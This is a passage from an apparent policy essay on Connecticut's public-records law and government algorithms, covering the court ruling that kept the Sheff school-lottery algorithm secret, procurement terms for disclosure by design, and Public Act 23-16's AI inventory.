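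The trade-secret exemption is the wrong way to prevent gaming, because the risk that people will exploit a rule doesn't give the rule economic value. Connecticut's legislature addressed a similar problem by including a separate exemption in the act for test questions and scoring keys. If secrecy is essential to a fair lottery, the legislature could write an exemption for that too, and it would have to defend the choice in public.

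The public has good reasons to want to check this lottery. Inside Investigator reported that state auditors found officials had sometimes bypassed an earlier version to admit particular students. In 2018, Hartford families sued over a rule that reserved a quarter of the seats for white or Asian students. They dropped the suit after the state agreed to stop using race as a deciding factor and, from 2022, to use socioeconomic factors instead. Those families could challenge the quota because they knew about it, but a family that suspects the new factors are unfair doesn't know how much they count.

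The department seemed to see some value in openness when it bought the software. Its *Scope of Work for School Choice Application and Lottery System* listed more transparency for families as one of its aims.

### Why the court allowed the department to withhold the records

The Superior Court ruled in early 2025. The Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *2025 Court Decisions* (2025) includes the ruling, and Ground News' *Court rules school lottery algorithm exempt from FOIA* (2025) dates Inside Investigator's report on it to April 1. The court relied on section 1-210(b)(4), which exempts records of strategy and negotiations in pending litigation involving the agency until the case is finally adjudicated or otherwise settled.

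The litigation, *Sheff v. O'Neill*, began in 1989, when parents of 18 children in the Hartford area sued the state over segregated and unequal schools. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled in their favor in 1996. It found that drawing school districts along town lines had been central to the segregation, but it didn't tell the state how to fix the problem. The state expanded magnet schools and other options, and the two sides reached several settlements.

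In January 2022 the parties reached an agreement that became a permanent injunction. The state promised to spend at least $22 million over ten years and open nearly 3,000 more seats in magnet, vocational and suburban schools, according to Connecticut Public (2022). About 3,300 Black and Latino students from Hartford had been left without a seat each year. The placement algorithm helps decide which children get the seats. Court oversight will end after ten years if the state meets 95 percent of the demand from Hartford students.

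The court reasoned that the *Sheff* case was still pending because the injunction lets the plaintiffs return to court "at any time within the next ten years" if they think the state is breaking the injunction's material terms. In its view, a case is over only when nobody can alter or undo the settlement or decision.

This argument has some merit. The state still has years of work to do under the *Sheff* agreement, and the plaintiffs can ask the court to step in if it falls short. The act's definition of pending litigation also includes a lawsuit served on an agency to enforce a legal right, which is how *Sheff* began.

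But the exemption also ends when the parties have "otherwise settled" the case, and they did settle. In announcing its progress in 2025, the department itself referred to "the final *Sheff v. O'Neill* settlement." People who settle a lawsuit can usually go back to court if the other side breaks the deal. If that possibility keeps a case pending, the words "otherwise settled" have little effect.

The ruling could also reach well beyond schools, because lawsuits over public institutions often lead to decades of court supervision. Connecticut's child-welfare department was under a federal consent decree from 1991 to 2022, including the whole time it used the risk tool that the clinic asked about. Under the court's reasoning, the department might have been able to withhold records about that tool if they counted as strategy.

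The bigger problem with the ruling is that it treats the placement algorithm as strategy. The same court, the Connecticut Superior Court, had upheld a more ordinary use of the exemption in October 2023, in *Energy Policy Advocates v. Freedom of Information Commission*. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on the case, the attorney general's office had redacted documents produced in response to a request for emails and letters between its legal staff and two outside attorneys who worked on environmental and climate cases. Lawyers' discussions of how to handle a case are strategy, but the department uses its formula to assign children to schools, and it would need some such rule to fill popular schools even if nobody had sued. Similarly, a police department sued over its traffic stops shouldn't be able to withhold its traffic-stop manual as litigation strategy.

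The department could answer that the formula is how it tries to comply with the injunction, so the plaintiffs could use it to argue that the state should do more. This is a better argument for withholding discussions of alternatives than for withholding the rules in use, which are not strategy. In 2017, for example, the director testified that one group of magnet schools had refused the sorting method that worked best for integration. A memo about whether the state should force such a group to change before the next court hearing might well be strategy.

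The director gave that explanation of the lottery in open court in the *Sheff* case, when questioned by the state's own lawyer. The lottery has changed since then, and choosing to explain one version doesn't oblige the state to release the next. But the testimony suggests that the state could defend itself in *Sheff* without hiding how it sorted applicants.

The court's ruling did not change the commission's answer to the trade-secret question, since the judge allowed the department to withhold the records for another reason. The commission's list of 2025 court decisions includes no appellate ruling in the case. In November 2025, the Connecticut State Department of Education's *Connecticut Exceeds First Major Benchmark in Sheff v O'Neill Settlement Agreement* (2025) reported that the state had met 96 percent of Hartford families' demand for seats in entry grades. The state's next goal is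 to meet demand in every grade by the 2028–29 school year. The algorithm was still secret, and if the exemption lasts as long as the injunction, the department may not have to release it until at least 2032.

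## What should contracts and statutes require agencies to disclose?

An agency could avoid many of these disputes by deciding what the public may see before it buys a program. If it waits until after signing the contract, it may already have promised the vendor secrecy, and it can't release a test report it never requested. This approach, called disclosure by design, puts the terms of public access into the contract or a statute before the agency starts using the program.

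Agencies often don't know enough to do this on their own. Kelsey Eberly, a clinical lecturer at Yale Law School, said in Route Fifty's *AI Is Used Widely, but Lawmakers Have Set Few Rules* (2023) that agencies trust AI tools but "don't even necessarily understand them." A toolkit for advocates from the AI Now Institute (2023), a research group, says procurement officers often lack the technical expertise to evaluate what they are buying. They are also unlikely to know which documents to demand.

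### What the clinic proposed

Venkatachalam's CT Mirror article calls for new legislation and cites Idaho as one example. Idaho bars anyone who builds or uses a pretrial risk-assessment tool from claiming that it is a trade secret, so the ban covers agencies as well as companies. A similar Connecticut rule for all government algorithms would have removed the Department of Administrative Services' stated reason for refusing the clinic's request.

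Venkatachalam also wants laws that require impact assessments, which are written reviews of how an automated decision system may affect people, and that make agencies publish the results. The article cites Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as a model. Venkatachalam accepts that full transparency may not be feasible and presents assessments as a way to hold agencies accountable while protecting trade secrets.

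Idaho's rule removes the secrecy, while an assessment leaves it in place, so the public has to rely on whoever wrote the review. Assessment requirements are probably easier to pass, but an agency that already wants a program has an obvious reason to write a favorable assessment.

The clinic also saw a need for education. According to DesRoches in CT Mirror, the students pointed out that access to an algorithm is only part of the solution, because enough people have to understand it.

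The clinic had asked each agency how it acquired its algorithm, but Venkatachalam's article doesn't propose contract terms. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that an agency makes policy when it buys a machine-learning system. Someone has to decide what the system predicts and which mistakes are worse, such as missing a child in danger or investigating an innocent family. If the agency treats the system as an ordinary purchase, the vendor makes those decisions. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make them openly, with advice from experts and the public.

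### The contracts that section 1-218 covers

Connecticut already requires public access terms in some contracts. Section 1-218, reproduced in the Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *Certain contracts for performance of governmental functions*, covers contracts worth more than $2.5 million under which a private party performs a "governmental function." Each contract must entitle the agency to a copy of the related records and state that those records are subject to the FOI Act.

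The school-lottery contract would have been too small to qualify. The clinic put the algorithm's cost at more than $650,000, about a quarter of the threshold. A much larger contract would probably have failed too, because of how the act defines a governmental function. According to the Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *The Connecticut Freedom of Information Act*, the contractor must run a public program and take part in decisions that bind the agency. The definition excludes "the mere provision of goods or services," which would cover companies that turn the education department's placement rules into software or send risk scores to caseworkers.

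Section 1-218, which the legislature passed in 2001, fits cases where a company takes over a whole program, such as a job-training scheme. But a company that supplies software can shape a program without running it. The legislature could close this gap by removing the price threshold for automated decision systems and counting supplying one as a governmental function. Vendors could still claim trade secrets, because the FOI Act's exemptions would apply to the records along with its right of access.

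An agency can put similar terms into a smaller contract without waiting for the legislature, but it should collect the documents rather than rely on a right to request them. The act's definition of a public record includes copies that an agency is entitled to "by law or contract under section 1-218," and a court might decide that this wording excludes smaller contracts. The definition clearly covers a report that the agency has received.

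### Buying a scoring tool

Suppose a Connecticut department wants a program that scores applicants for caseworker jobs from 1 to 100 and recommends an interview for everyone above 70. The vendor built the program using records of people hired by other agencies.

Before signing, the department should get a written description of what the score predicts, which facts it uses and where the training data came from. To show why the data matters, Venkatachalam told the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights about a hiring program that Amazon built from ten years of data on its own workforce. That workforce included relatively few women, and the program ended up screening women out.

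The department should then test the program on its own staff. Suppose it has 400 caseworkers, 300 white and 100 Black, whom it hired without the program. The vendor scores their original applications, and the department compares the scores with the ratings their supervisors later gave them. The program looks useful, because 161 of the 200 caseworkers who score above 70 have good ratings (about 81 percent), compared with 118 of the other 200 (59 percent).

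The results by race are less encouraging. Among white caseworkers, 126 of the 150 with high scores have good ratings, compared with 84 of the 150 with low scores. Among Black caseworkers, the figures are 35 of 50 and 34 of 50, so the score is almost no help in finding the Black applicants who would do the job well. The advisory committee's report calls this problem differential validity. A program can recommend equal shares of each group and still pick the wrong people from one of them. The department would miss this if it asked only for overall accuracy. (Even the full test has limits, because supervisors may be biased and nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.)

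The contract should let the department repeat the test every year and after each major update, because the vendor could change the program after passing. It should also let an independent examiner read the source code under a confidentiality agreement.

The contract should limit secrecy claims too. Before signing, the vendor could mark each passage it considers a trade secret, explain how a competitor would profit from it, and agree that the rest is public. A vendor that had agreed to publish its test results would find it hard to argue later that it had made reasonable efforts to keep them secret, which the trade-secret exemption requires. The department shouldn't promise more secrecy than the FOI Act allows.

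For this purchase, a sensible division might look like this:

| Subject | What the department publishes | What can stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Price, length and each side's duties | Details that would help someone break into the system |
| Design | What the score predicts, the facts it uses and roughly how much each counts | Source code and exact weights |
| Training data | Its origin, its dates and the groups it covers | Individual people's files |
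| Testing | Methods and results, overall and by group | Data that could identify an employee |
| Use | The cutoff, staff instructions and how often staff overrule the score | Notes on individual applicants |

The exact weights stay secret here because a competitor could copy them and applicants could put whatever earns points on their forms. A state that writes its own home-care formula has neither excuse for secrecy.

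### What Connecticut adopted

The advisory committee's March 2023 recommendations drew partly on the clinic's findings. The committee asked the legislature and state agencies for a public dashboard of agencies that use automated decision-making, tests before each system is used, and frequent independent audits with published results. It also wanted people to be able to opt out or appeal to a human, or at least get a public explanation of why they couldn't opt out.

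The committee was less precise about records law. It found that the trade-secret exemption blocks information people need to judge an algorithm's effects. It wanted the FOI Act to include a right of access that covers reviews of an algorithm's results, but it did not say whether that right should override the exemption. Unless the legislature settled that question, agencies could keep refusing requests.

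The legislature was already working on a bill, but state senator James Maroney, who was leading the effort, said in CT Examiner's *CT Seeks Stricter AI Regulations After Federal Report Suggests Algorithm Bias* (2023) that changing the FOI laws was beyond its scope. He told CT News Junkie that such a change would have to come from a different legislative committee.

The Connecticut General Assembly's draft of May 2023 covered any "machine-based system" that a state agency used to make or support a critical decision, including decisions about education, jobs and government benefits. It would have required an inventory listing each system's purpose, the data it used, any evidence that it worked, whether it had discriminated unlawfully and whether it had been disclosed transparently under the FOI Act. An official could have ordered an agency to stop using a system that broke the state's procedures.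 But the draft expressly didn't require anyone to disclose a trade secret.

In April, analysts had estimated that the bill would cost about $3.6 million over two years, and its supporters were looking for savings. For a later version, the Connecticut General Assembly's fiscal note (2023) predicted a one-time cost of $100,000 for writing policies and no initial cost for the inventory "due to a lack of systems using artificial intelligence."

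The final law, Public Act 23-16, is the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023). It has three main requirements for state agencies:

- The Department of Administrative Services must publish an annual inventory of AI systems. For each one, it must give the name and any vendor, describe what the system does, and record whether it informs decisions and whether it had an impact assessment before use.
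- The Office of Policy and Management must write policies for buying, using and checking these systems.
- Since February 2024, an agency must assess a new system for unlawful discrimination before using it.

The act gave the clinic part of what it wanted. It requires agencies to assess the impact of their systems but not to publish the results, and the inventory records only whether an assessment took place. The required assessment also focuses on discrimination, so a program that was equally wrong about everyone could pass. Maroney had told CT Examiner that an outside party would be the ideal evaluator. Under the act, agencies assess their own systems first and the Department of Administrative Services checks them later, even though that department gave the clinic almost no information about its own hiring algorithm.

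The act did not change the FOI exemptions, but it still helps requesters. Written assessments are public records, and requesters can use the inventory, a list the clinic did not have in 2021, to see which ones to ask for.

The State of Connecticut's *AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024) set out the purchasing rules. Agencies must document each system's capabilities, intended use and contracts, with particular attention to its methods, inputs and outputs. This addresses much of the clinic's complaint about how little the agencies knew. Contracts must include language to prevent unlawful discrimination and require vendors to give notice if they later add AI features. Agencies should also have vendors agree to ongoing monitoring. These terms protect the state as a customer, but they do not limit a vendor's trade-secret claims against the public.

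### What the inventory shows

The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services' *AI Inventory* lists 28 systems. Many are ordinary office products, such as Microsoft Teams, Grammarly and Canva. The department reports that all 28 have had an impact assessment and that only one, the cybersecurity program CrowdStrike, is used in decision-making.

That last figure is hard to believe. The act's test is whether a system makes, informs or materially supports "a conclusion, decision or judgment." The inventory includes a program that looks for fraud in claims submitted to the state treasurer's office and another that scores students' written answers. A teacher can override the second program's score, but the score still informs the teacher's judgment. The department seems to be counting only systems that act on their own, which makes the inventory much less useful for finding programs that affect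 people's lives.

The list omits the school lottery and a program for choosing state employees. The act's definition of artificial intelligence may explain why the lottery is missing. It mostly covers systems that learn from data or perform tasks requiring humanlike thought, while the lottery applies fixed priorities by a method from 1962. The May draft would have covered the lottery because it is a machine-based system that decides who gets a school place. By switching from automated decisions to AI, the legislature probably excluded one of the algorithms that had prompted the clinic's study.

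The state's open-data record for the list, *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* (2024), has an issue date of December 24, 2024, almost a year after the act's first deadline. The department may have published a list elsewhere earlier. The record was last modified in December 2025.

In 2026 the state passed another law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Governor Ned Lamont's office announced on June 2 that he had signed it (*Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). According to the General Assembly's bill analysis (2026), one section requires the annual inventory to contain more information, and another restricts state agencies' use of AI. More detail about each system would help, but the inventory would still omit the lottery if the department still considers it outside the definition.

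In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued new AI rules for federal agencies in memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22. The first keeps annual public inventories of AI systems and requires testing and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The second covers purchasing. Neither governs Connecticut's purchases, but the focus on a system's effects resembles the approach the state's legislature abandoned in 2023.

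### Objections to disclosure rules

One objection to disclosing source code is that most people would learn little from it. Brauneis and Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* supports this objection, which is a good reason to ask for the design documents and test results first.

One important use of code is to check whether a program follows the rules an agency has announced, but this doesn't always require publishing the code. The education department could publish its placement rules along with several hundred invented applicants and the seats its software assigned them. A programmer could then apply the rules to the same applicants and compare the results. This wouldn't catch every bug, so an independent examiner should still see the code.

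Vendors might also stay away or charge more. Venkatachalam acknowledged the worry that companies would have less incentive to build algorithms if governments could make them public, but replied that companies may have little incentive to find and fix bias if nobody can examine their work. Both could be true, and some vendors probably would raise their prices. A small company might also struggle to pay for a validation study. The state could pay for the study itself and announce its disclosure terms before bidding, so that every bidder can account for the same obligations in its price. The state loses little by rejecting a vendor that won't show it any evidence that the product works.

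Better contracts are less able to address Bloch-Wehba's objection in *Transparency's AI Problem*. She argues that records laws react to decisions already made and depend too heavily on private vendors, and that the people an algorithm affects need a part in overseeing it. Connecticut's experience supports her. The May 2023 draft would have created a permanent advisory board that held public hearings on the state's procedures for automated systems. The final act instead created a temporary working group. Four of the group's ten voting seats went to representatives of industries that develop or use AI, and none was reserved for people subject to the state's algorithms. The head of the FOI Commission had a seat but no vote.

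Public hearings are more likely to draw vendors and advocacy groups than someone who might apply for a state job in two years. But in the caseworker example, people at a hearing before the purchase could at least ask whether supervisors' ratings are a good measure of job performance. By the time the department publishes its test results, it has already built its answer to that question into the score.
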